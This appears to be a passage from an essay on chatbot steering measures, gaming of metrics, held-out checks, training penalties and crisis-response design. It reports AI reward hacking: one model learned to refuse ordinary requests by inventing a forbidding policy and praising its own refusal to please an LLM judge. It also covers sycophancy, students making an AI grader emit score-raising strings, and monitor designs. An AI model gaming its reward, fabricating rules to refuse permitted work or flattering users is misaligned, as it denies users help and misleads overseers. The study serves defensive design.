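Observers are expensive, so researchers turned to the software's logs. They write rules for patterns such as rapid guessing, or train a classifier on short stretches of activity that people have labelled. Human labels can be quite consistent. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled clips of eight actions each from a chemistry tutor. Their agreement was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they found gaming in 39 of 117 clips.

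The ten students in that study had to say aloud what they were thinking. While gaming, they often talked for longer than at other times. They processed information and noticed their errors more often, but planned less. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that systems that measure engagement by how much a user says could count gaming as interest.

Whether students game the software seems to depend more on its design than on their character. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which features of the interface and lessons, such as abstract hints, accounted for up to 56 percent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* links gaming to frustration more than to a general lack of engagement, and describes students who game the program when it doesn't meet their needs.

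Some behavior that looks like gaming may have another cause. *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (2019) compared groups of programming students who got different kinds of automatic feedback. Those who were told only what was wrong with their code asked for feedback much more often than the others. Someone looking at that group alone might have accused them of abusing the system. But they also performed worse, so they probably asked so often because the feedback didn't help them.

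The same caution applies to the student with the two statistical terms. If she sends angry messages because she has learned that they get her worked examples, she may simply need the examples, although the designer could call this gaming. The designer can test this by giving a random group of students a button that produces a worked example. If angry messages become rare in that group, the students were mostly using them to ask for examples.

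### What the interventions achieved

Baker found that when a teacher asks a student in a classroom to stop gaming, the student usually starts again as soon as the teacher walks away. In a laboratory, however, a colleague's students stopped when she told them to. A designer who tests a steering rule on paid volunteers may therefore see much less gaming than she will see among real users.

Zhang and colleagues report that software messages discouraging gaming have reduced it, while game-like rewards have had limited success. They argue for helping students set goals and plan their work, which fits their finding that students stop planning while gaming, but they did not test this approach.

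A more promising approach is to make the rule hard to exploit. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) describes a tutor that offers a hint when it predicts that a student needs one. The rule is complex, so students are unlikely to guess what triggers a hint, and anyone trying to trigger one would have to take useless steps. The hint is also only a partly worked step, so the student still has work to do. Students with this version gamed the tutor less than a control group did, as judged by hints requested too often or too quickly. Part of the difference may arise simply because a student who has just received a hint has less reason to ask for one.

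The hidden trigger in that design is hard to game but also hard for honest users to understand, and the backlash against ChatGPT's router shows how they may react to decisions they can't see. The other safeguard, offering help that takes some effort to use, doesn't have this drawback, because even a student who games the trigger will have to learn a little. A support bot could do something similar by asking an angry caller to describe the problem before it connects him to a human agent. This would take the caller some effort and save the agent time.

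### Gaming with AI tutors

Students have less need to trick a tutor that gives answers on request. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students in a university course on AI. More than 95 percent explained the matter directly or solved the task. How directly the model helped was related to what students wrote next, but it added little to predictions of exam results that already accounted for students' earlier achievement and behavior in the dialogue. This doesn't settle whether direct help does harm, because too few replies held back help to allow a comparison.

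*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that designers expect a dialogue while students want answers. It cites a 2024 study in which 94.18 percent of students showed some gaming behaviour, compared with 24 percent in Baker and colleagues' classrooms. These figures don't show that gaming has increased, because the definitions differ and the classroom observers saw each student for less than three minutes in total. The paper also cites a form of gaming that only a language model makes possible, in which students got an AI grader to output particular strings of text that gave them high scores for work that didn't meet the criteria.

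Students may turn to another chatbot if a tutor refuses to give answers. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) gave programming students one of four AI teaching assistants, which differed in teaching style and in whether they had the context of the problem. Of 132 students, 20 admitted using another chatbot during the experiment. The share was highest, at 7 of 30 (23 percent), for the assistant that had the context and guided students with questions. It was 9 to 15 percent for the other three, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most common complaint was that the assistant gave too little support or was too general and inflexible.

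This kind of adaptation leaves almost no trace in the logs. The students with that assistant also sent the shortest messages on average. A designer who saw only the conversations might mistake this for efficiency, even though some of the students were getting their answers from a competitor. To find out, she has to ask the students, as was done in this experiment, or compare their work with what they discussed.

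Gaming also damages the data used to build later versions. Tutoring systems often estimate a student's knowledge from the sequence of right and wrong answers, a method called knowledge tracing. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) describes gaming as "poisoning" these data, because progress in the software no longer reflects learning. Earlier work it cites found that students who game show little or no improvement over time. A company that includes these students when fitting its model may conclude that a good lesson teaches nothing, or that a student who clicked through the hints is ready for harder work. The same problem arises when a router is trained on data from users who have worked out how to influence it. Removing every suspicious record is risky, because some come from people who were only looking for better help.

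### Users who hide their distress

Some users will want a lower reading. Suppose a chatbot switches to a stricter model when displayed distress reaches 6, and ten users have real levels from 1 to 10. If each is willing to understate distress by up to 3 points to keep the usual model, those at 6, 7 and 8 will all display a 5. The number of switches falls from five to two and average displayed distress falls from 5.5 to 4.9, so a dashboard would show an improvement even though the users' real distress hasn't changed.

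The designer could lower the threshold to 3, which would again catch everyone at 6 or above if all of them hide what they feel. But it would also switch honest users at 3, 4 and 5, who have only mild distress and would then have a reason to hide it too.

Most people who learn to avoid triggering the switch were probably never in serious distress, since most alarms for a rare state are false. Someone whose role-playing game keeps triggering it will look for wording that doesn't, and may share that wording. A person in a real crisis can then use it to avoid the switch too. Hiding distress also leaves the usual model with less information, so it may miss the problem even if it would have responded well to a message that stated the distress openly.

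A high reading can do more than trigger a change of model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a feature that alerts parents with linked accounts when its system detects acute distress in their teenager. In May 2026, it introduced trusted contacts for adults. ChatGPT may notify a person the user has chosen in advance if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of suicide. These features could save lives, but they also give some users, especially teenagers who fear their parents' reaction, a stronger reason to keep quiet or use another chatbot.

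The complaints about ChatGPT's router show that the motive exists. One user in the November thread objected that the routing shut out people who are "safe and want to vent/unmask in chat". Unmasking here means no longer hiding traits that others might find odd. The user evidently valued being able to speak openly and felt that the router had taken that away. But the comment doesn't show that anyone wrote less openly as a result, and a thread of complaints can't show how common that is.

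A designer could measure how much users hide their distress by running an experiment with volunteers. She gives everyone the same chatbot but tells a random half that it will switch to a more cautious model if they seem distressed. Afterwards, everyone answers a confidential questionnaire about how they felt, which has no effect on the chatbot. If both halves report the same distress but the informed half wrote calmer messages, the informed users were hiding their distress. She couldn't responsibly recruit people in crisis, so the result would apply to ordinary worries and might underestimate concealment among the people for whom it is most dangerous.

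## Keeping an independent check on the measure

The questionnaire in that experiment is useful because its answers don't affect what the chatbot does. A designer can build the same kind of check into a running system with a held-out measure, which is a second measure of the goal that she never uses for steering or training. For the student who confuses two statistical terms, this could be a short exercise the next day.

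### A second measure of a different kind

As the failed diagnostic for legal answers showed, a second measure is no check if it shares the first one's mistakes. Each can be written as the goal plus errors:

steering measure = goal + shared error + own error

held-out measure = goal + shared error + own error

A gap opens only if the model exploits an error that the held-out measure doesn't share.

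Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as a held-out judge. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then trained three chat models to get high scores from these smaller judges. When the small judges scored replies without reasoning first, most of the chat models eventually got close to the maximum score from them, while the large judge's scores rose and then fell. Making the small judges bigger only delayed the fall. A judge with 14 billion parameters had agreed closely with the large one on existing replies (87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement), so that test did not predict the fall.

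When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose along with theirs, but the researchers read the replies and found that one model, based on Llama, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It invented a policy that forbade the request and added a note praising its own refusal. The large judge still scored these replies highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent.

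A second language model reading the same text is therefore a weak check, even with different instructions. The designer needs a measure that a persuasive reply can't influence so easily, such as whether a customer has to contact support again about the same problem. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) records what users think of a sycophantic assistant, how their opinions change, and how good their finished writing is. It also helps to have people read a random sample of replies, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals.

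Even without gaming, the two measures will drift apart somewhat. Suppose half of the steering measure's variance is noise, and a company keeps whichever version scores highest. With both measures expressed in standard deviations above the first release, the goal should improve about half as much as the score.

| Version | Steering measure | Held-out measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
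| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Noise alone could explain the gap up to version 3. After that, the held-out measure stops rising and then falls while the steering measure keeps climbing, which is a much stronger sign of gaming. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern after giving a judge a known bias, such as one towards self-praising replies. The scores diverged at very different points in different runs, so a single check at the end of training isn't enough. Some affected models got worse at the kind of task they had trained on but hardly declined on general benchmarks, which had also failed to detect the targeting of gameable users.

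A held-out measure also becomes less reliable the more a company uses it to choose between versions. If the company picks the best of 20 equally good versions by their held-out scores, the winner will typically score about 1.9 standard errors above average by luck alone. The company can slow this decline in reliability by checking the measure only on fixed dates and keeping another one in reserve.

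### Leaving some conversations unsteered

A held-out measure can show that users are doing worse, but not whether steering is the cause. To find out, the designer leaves a random share of users unsteered. The system still measures their conversations and records when it would have intervened.

Suppose 2 percent of unsteered conversations end in a complaint, and she wants to notice if steering raises this to 3 percent. The number of conversations she needs in each group is

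n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

Detecting a rise to only 2.5 percent would take about 13,800 conversations per group.

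The groups don't have to be equal. If she leaves 5 percent of conversations unsteered, she needs about 1,660 of those and 31,500 steered ones, so a large service can withhold the intervention from fewer people. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but several conversations with the same person are not. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2 between them, she must multiply n by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, giving about 6,900 per group.

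An overall complaint rate can hide a serious effect. If the system intervenes in only 5 percent of conversations, complaints in those would have to rise by 20 percentage points to move the overall rate from 2 to 3 percent. A better check is to compare the conversations in which the system intervened with unsteered ones in which it would have intervened. The comparison should include everything from the first trigger onwards, because steering can affect whether there is a second trigger.

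Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, compared triggered intervention with the same amount of intervention at random moments. They tested models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A common correction adjusts the model's word probabilities at every step. HALMES applies it only when the model's internal attention patterns suggest that a mistake is coming, which was about 70 percent of steps. With HALMES, 12.3 percent of the objects mentioned in descriptions of 100 images were invented, compared with 13.1 percent with constant correction and 14.6 percent with correction at a random 70 percent of steps. Timing the correction well helped here, although timing made no difference in the reasoning experiment described earlier.

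Hu and colleagues also found that, in most settings, HALMES rescued around 60 percent of the outputs that constant correction had made worse, but it spoiled some that constant correction had improved. A steering system that helps on average may likewise harm some users, so the designer should look for groups that do worse than similar users without steering.

### Withholding a safety intervention

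Leaving people unsteered is harder to justify when the intervention is a response to suicidal messages than when nobody knows whether it helps, as with a slightly gentler tone. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a control group of 3,800 conversations would contain about 13 such cases. The study argues that immediate safety should come first for users in acute crisis, even ahead of their autonomy.

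Testing a crisis response can still be acceptable, because an untested response may do harm, for instance by teaching people to hide their distress. If everyone gets the untested response, there is no comparison that would reveal the harm.

 

An untested response may do harm, for instance by teaching people to hide their distress. If everyone gets it, there is no comparison group to reveal the harm.

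A reasonable compromise is to keep the crisis response on for everyone and randomise only the milder interventions. To study the crisis response itself, the designer can compare two versions that clinicians consider acceptable, such as giving a helpline number and offering to connect the user to a person. This shows which version works better, but not whether either is better than no response. If she can't launch the response everywhere at once, she can launch it in regions in a random order and use those still waiting as a temporary control group.

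An independent ethics board should review the plan and set a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse. The rule needs a stricter threshold than 5 percent, because someone who checks the results every day will eventually see a statistically significant difference by chance.

### Limits within a conversation

These comparisons take days or weeks, so the system also needs limits that act at once. The simplest is a cap on the strength of each intervention, which reduces the damage from one wrong reading and keeps the loop gain down. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested several ways of stopping models from helping with harmful requests. Blocking more replies consistently reduced harmful help, but one of the other methods did not always work better when applied more strongly. Aggressive intervention also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, even when little harm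 was left to prevent. A designer can set the cap at the lowest strength that achieves most of the benefit. Small interventions still add up over 30 turns, so she may also need to cap their total number.

The system can also switch on and off rapidly when a reading hovers around the threshold. The usual remedy, hysteresis, is to set a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. The table compares a single threshold of 0.70 with a system that switches on at 0.70 and off below 0.50.

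| Turn | Reading | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | off | off |
| 2 | 0.71 | on | on |
| 3 | 0.68 | off | on |
| 4 | 0.72 | on | on |
| 5 | 0.66 | off | on |
| 6 | 0.71 | on | on |
| 7 | 0.58 | off | on |
| 8 | 0.48 | off | off |

The chatbot changes its manner six times in eight turns with one threshold, but twice with two. The distance between the thresholds should be well above the detector's ordinary noise, which the designer can estimate by scoring the same messages repeatedly. HALMES uses two thresholds for this reason, together with the trend in its risk score. However, two thresholds can keep an intervention on after it is no longer needed. If a user's clipped style always produces a reading of 0.55, one false alarm will keep the intervention on for the rest of the conversation.

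A waiting period helps when the stronger response is hard to undo. In *SOMA* (2026), a fast model monitors a slower one while it reasons. At each pause, the fast model estimates the probability p that something specific is going wrong, and the system updates a running total:

S ← max(0, S + log(p / (1 − p)))

At the first sign of trouble, the system only issues a reminder and resets the total to zero. It cuts off the reasoning and takes over only if the total then passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 after the reminder add 1.39 and 2.20, enough for a takeover. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel out, and the episode ends. The slower model can ignore a mistaken reminder but can't recover from a mistaken takeover, so the developers set the threshold separately for each combination of models and monitor. Repeated detector mistakes add up, as they do in the integral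 term in PID steering.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends a longer series of steps for conversations that seem increasingly risky. The system asks what the user intends, then requires extra confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model and finally ends the session. That order makes sense against an attacker, but ending the session could be the worst response to someone in distress. The system also shouldn't have to go through the earlier steps before acting on signs of immediate danger.

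Finally, every intervention needs an end. A designer might let it expire after five turns unless a new reading renews it, and have the system return to its default behaviour if the detector fails. She would also need to limit renewals for the user with the clipped style. The steered replies stay in the context even after the system returns to its default.

### Keeping training close to a trusted model

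In the training loop, the usual limit is a penalty for moving away from a model that the company already trusts. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ trusted model)

The KL divergence is the sum of P × log(P / Q) over all possible replies, where P is a reply's probability under the new model and Q its probability under the trusted one. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the trusted one.

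Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting a model's KL divergence from a trusted model can fail completely when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the trusted model writes a certain odd reply once in a million times, and a flaw in the scorer gives that reply a reward of 10,000. If training makes the reply a thousand times more common, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 because 99.9 percent of replies are the same as before. In the extreme case, the reward grows without limit while the model becomes no more useful.

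The KL penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the reply's real quality, and relaxing it then yields a better model. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models were consistent with light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. A designer can rule out the extreme failure by using a bounded reward, such as a frustration score between 0 and 1. Ordinary gaming is still possible, and a KL penalty did not prevent it in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

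Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a different penalty from the correlation r between the measure and the goal under the trusted model's behaviour. Training maximises

average measure − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the measure's standard deviation under the trusted model. The chi-squared divergence, χ², grows much faster than KL when the new model does things the trusted one almost never did. They proved that

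gain in goal ≥ (gain in measure − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. Take r = 0.6 and a gain in the measure of 1. If χ² is 1, the goal must have improved by at least (1 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.33. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −1, so the goal may have got worse.

In their chatbot test, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model to represent the goal. The median score on this measure was 16.4 for the trusted model and 9.2 after training without a penalty. It was 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one they used. They found that the larger reward model could also be gamed under enough pressure.

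The choice mattered more in a simulation of insulin dosing, where small changes in each dose led to very different blood sugar levels. Penalising changes in the resulting situations and actions improved on the trusted policy, while penalising changes in single actions did not. Long conversations may behave similarly, since slightly warmer replies can add up to a very different conversation. To apply the formula, though, a designer needs to estimate r, which requires independent data about the goal. Staying close to the trusted model also preserves any faults it has.

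A newer alternative, gradient regularization, steers training away from points where small changes to the model would change the reward sharply. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that it usually beat the KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodically updating the trusted model worked slightly better. The models were small, so it is unclear how well these results apply to a large chatbot.

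### Feedback after the consequences are known

A user who rates a conversation as it ends has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot may have influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two values that training could reward:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user now believes

hindsight value = expected benefit, given outcomes predicted independently of the chatbot's claims

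A chatbot can raise the foresight value, but not the hindsight value, by making the user too optimistic. Because real outcomes take time and can hurt people, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcomes and had a simulated user give the feedback.

They then tested the trained chatbots by having 200 people use them for a shopping task. Each person needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price.

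| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company looking only at them would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. But shopping is an easy case, because a television either has the feature or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

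Merely asking users again later may not help. *Who's in Charge?* identified about 50 cases in which people came to believe elaborate falsehoods, and many appeared to have acted on them. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The participants in the shopping study could correct their ratings because somebody told them whether the product was suitable. The student could likewise rate the explanation after seeing her marks.

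### Penalties for changing what users want

A system can also raise satisfaction by changing users until they are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this in simulated users of a recommender, the kind of system that selects posts or videos. Their training objective adds up three scores for the same chosen items:

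value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under "natural" preferences

Natural preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The two constants set the weights. If the system has made someone love content she would otherwise have disliked, the first score is high and the other two are low.

With equal weights, the ordinary long-term recommender scored 7.49, −0.08 and −1.09, for a total of 6.33. The penalised one scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, for a total of 16.05. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might well refuse to accept it. The method also worked when they had to learn from past behaviour how preferences change, although the learned model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised recommender.

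The simulation was designed to reward manipulation, and nobody can observe a real person's preferences as directly as the simulated ones. For a steered chatbot, the unsteered control group could supply the natural baseline. The penalty would still count some good changes as harm, such as a student starting to enjoy statistics, so it is better suited to a system that should leave people's tastes alone than to one meant to teach.

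### Testing whole conversations

Tests of single replies miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose each reply multiplies the odds that a user assigns to a false belief by 1.05. One reply raises her confidence from 50 to 51 percent, which no reviewer would notice, but forty replies raise it to 88 percent.

In an interactive evaluation, the evaluator studies a whole conversation and measures its effect on the user as well as the text. She chooses a realistic purpose, such as deciding whether to leave a job, and records the user's beliefs, confidence and plans beforehand. The user then talks to either the steered or the unsteered version for as long as such a conversation normally lasts. Afterwards, the evaluator repeats the measurements and, if dependence is a concern, checks what the user can do without the chatbot. She also needs to include different kinds of users, since a style that suits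 a confident adult may mislead a lonely teenager.

Records of real conversations contain natural behaviour and rare cases, but they raise privacy problems and seldom establish causes. Experiments with volunteers can, but they cost more and are usually short. Simulated users allow thousands of long conversations, including ones too dangerous to try on people, but they may react differently from real users and tend to understate the differences between groups. A sensible order is to search for failures with simulated users, confirm the milder ones with volunteers and then look for the same patterns in real conversations. The simulated users have to respond to each new reply, whereas the test of activation capping used replayed messages.

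### What to keep secret

Keeping a measure secret makes it harder for users to game, but someone who doesn't know that a system has labelled her "distressed" can't object when the label is wrong. Users can also work out parts of a secret measure, as they did with some of the triggers for ChatGPT's router. Secrecy gives almost no protection against a model in training, which can learn to exploit a measure from the rewards alone.

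The two kinds of measure should be treated differently. A steering measure affects individual people, so they should be able to find out that the system is steering, what state it has inferred and how to correct that inference. The company can disclose this without publishing the exact threshold. Disclosure will make some gaming easier, but the designer can reduce the damage by openly offering what people would otherwise game the system to get, such as a button for a human agent.

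A held-out measure isn't used to make decisions about individual users, so keeping its details private harms them much less. It can still influence which version everyone gets, and if only the company sees it, the company can quietly drop it when the results are bad. An outside auditor could keep a description of the measure, written before the launch, and compare it with what the company later reports.

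## Deciding whether to steer automatically and who may switch it off

A designer who has a tested measure and an independent check on it still has to decide whether the system should act on the readings automatically. The system could only observe, act after a person approves, act for users who opt in, or always act. In the table, the conversation loop is closed if a reading can affect the next one and open otherwise.

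| Arrangement | Conversation loop | Who bears the cost of false alarms | Who bears the cost of missed or late help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Open | Staff who look into them | Every user who needed help |
| Act after approval | Closed through a person | Reviewers, and users if reviewers approve carelessly | Users who wait for a decision |
| Act if the user opts in | Closed for volunteers | Volunteers | Users who did not opt in |
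| Act always | Closed for everyone | Every user flagged by mistake | Users the detector misses |

Under any of the four, the training loop closes once the company uses the readings to retrain the model or to choose between versions.

Most alarms for a rare state are false, so who has to handle them matters a good deal. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and accepts that a detector must raise some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. At that rate, a detector that catches 90 percent of these messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises 450 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones per million messages.

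If the system responds to every alarm, the users behind those 9,995 messages get a response they didn't need. If a person must approve each response first, at two minutes each, the reviews take about 350 hours, and a reviewer who sees so few real cases may start to dismiss alarms without reading them. An article from Carleton University distinguishes a person who decides on risky actions beforehand from one who supervises an autonomous system and can override it. Supervision takes far less time, but a mistaken response reaches the user before anyone can stop it.

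### Two proposals for measuring without steering

Christian Pohl, in *Proposal*, a 2026 draft on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a Dialog-Dynamic Monitoring System for long conversations. It has five indices:

- Constraint Override Incidence is how often later replies override an explicit instruction, for example by renaming headings in a document that the user only wanted to extend.
- Resolution Reversion Rate is how often the chatbot treats a settled topic as unsettled, for example by bringing back safety warnings.
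- Cross-Topic Contamination Index covers material from a closed topic that turns up in an unrelated one.
- Discursive Mode Shift Frequency counts unannounced changes of manner, such as from analytical to empathic.
- Emergent Pattern Density tracks new patterns of response, such as an unfamiliar way of formatting.

Pohl calls the system "a diagnostic instrument, not an intervention mechanism". Developers see the indices on a dashboard, grouped by session or conversation type. The system does not rank users. He acknowledges that it would make classification errors and could detect patterns but not their causes.

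*Exchange-Health Monitoring for Human–AI Systems* (Horrocks, 2026) proposes a locally hosted monitor for harm that builds up over many exchanges, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. A session reader checks single conversations as they happen, and a trajectory reader goes through transcripts and the chatbot's stored memories on a schedule. The design rules out training feedback, lets only a human close the loop, and requires a public evaluation criterion and full auditability. Horrocks published it as a defensive disclosure, meant to stop anyone from patenting the idea.

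Both are proposals by individuals, and neither reports a trial. Horrocks's ban on training feedback blocks the most direct way for a model to learn to satisfy the monitor. Because the criterion is public, outsiders can check whether it makes sense, but developers also know exactly what to aim for.

### How an observed number becomes a target

Pohl suggests evaluating his system partly by comparing the indices before and after developers change the chatbot. This is a natural use of a dashboard, but it can also turn an observe-only measure into a target.

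The Resolution Reversion Rate is one example. Suppose that in 100 conversations the chatbot asks about the user's safety, and the user says she is fine and changes the subject. Ninety users are safe and ten are in danger. The table shows how often three invented versions of the chatbot return to the question.

| Version | Users who are fine | Users in danger | Reversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 48% |
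| B | 20 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 28% |
| C | 10 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 11% |

A team that wants a low index will release version C, which abandons nearly everyone in danger. The index then affects which version is released, even though nobody trained a model on it and no reading ever changed a conversation. It is purely observational only if the company keeps it out of decisions about training, releases, instructions and thresholds. Otherwise, the company should treat it as a steering measure and check it against a held-out measure.

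Real chatbots differ widely in this behaviour. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten referrals to outside help and then started talking about medieval history. After that, the chatbots recommended help again in 53.6 percent of conversations, and rates for individual chatbots ranged from 1.3 to 99.3 percent. The odds were ten times higher if the user had expressed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead. Returning to the subject is arguably right then, but Pohl's index could count it as a fault.

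### Emergencies and user choice

The case for mandatory steering is strongest in a crisis, when a person may be unable to choose and a mistake may be irreversible. Someone who turned steering off while well would still have it off when the crisis came. One participant in *Person-centred suicide prevention*, a study of people living with suicidality, recalled that "at my lowest, I often felt I needed them to take charge". Horrocks adds that people can't reliably notice when an exchange is going wrong, because the exchange changes the standard they judge it by.

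The best counterargument is that a compulsory response can be wrong and can frighten people away. Participants in the same study feared drastic interventions if they sought help late. Experts also don't fully agree on what a good response looks like. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

Users also have good reasons to want control. They know whether a dark message is part of a novel, and many resented ChatGPT's unannounced switching. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) recommends letting people control a chatbot's empathic behaviour. If a chatbot can't tell what someone wants, it should ask whether they want it to listen or give advice, without requesting more sensitive details.

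But people can't make a good choice about a risk they don't see, which is why the same paper calls for protective defaults. Many users may want both choice and protection. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), young people wanted control over their data but also wanted chatbots to recognise when a user is at risk and respond.

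These positions conflict less if the mandatory part only offers help. Reading a helpline number takes a contented user a few seconds, so the chatbot can show it whatever the settings are. Alerting a relative is hard to undo, so it needs much stronger evidence and preferably human review. Users can usually keep control of tone and choice of model.

An offer can still fail if the chatbot makes it once and does not repeat it. In Nepal and colleagues' test, every chatbot recommended outside help, and 99.7 percent of conversations had a recommendation in the first reply. But the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support.

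Repeating the offer is not obviously better. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked about the user's safety after the change of subject. Only 2 percent of the 8,818 replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, although asking this is a central part of suicide prevention training for laypeople. The simulated user always refused in the same words, and Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may have. The researchers leave open how persistent a chatbot should be.

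### Whether those who need help would decline it

If the people most in need tend to refuse help, an opt-in system will miss them. Nepal and colleagues cite help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms are less willing to seek help. But a review described in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* found that, among people at risk of suicide, those who received no formal care tended to have less severe suicidality and lower distress. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults* also reports more help-seeking among people with current or past suicidal thoughts.

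These findings may be compatible, since someone unwilling to seek help can still receive it if a relative or doctor steps in. A chatbot user alone at night has no such person, so willingness probably matters more there. *An exploration of suicidal ideation and attempts*, a Belgian survey, found that half of the people with suicidal thoughts who used no mental health care saw no need for it. Some may have lacked insight into their condition, while others may have been coping well. None of this research measured who turns on a setting in a chatbot, so a designer shouldn't assume that the people who need it will turn it on.

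Letting users opt in also biases the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are distressed, and 20 of them opt in, along with 450 of the other 900. Among the 470 volunteers, 4 percent are distressed, compared with 15 percent of the 530 who declined. Even if the steering does nothing, comparing the two groups will make it look very effective.

The designer can avoid this by offering the setting to a random half of users and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose 40 percent accept, and the share of users who end up distressed is 10 percent without the offer and 8 percent with it. Steering then reduced distress among those who accepted by 2 / 0.4 = 5 percentage points, provided the offer itself has no effect. This doesn't show what steering would do for people who declined.

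### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this exception does not cover detecting burnout or depression at work or in education.

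According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The law firm CMS lists examples that the Commission places outside the ban, including emotions inferred from written text, a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions, and an online language course. However, HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that keystrokes count as biometric data. So the ban would not cover a school tutor that scores what a student writes, but it might cover one that scores how she types. It would probably also cover a webcam system like Aura if a school used one.

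Article 5 also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Using signs of distress to sell a subscription to a child could fall under this ban, but giving a frustrated student a shorter explanation clearly would not.

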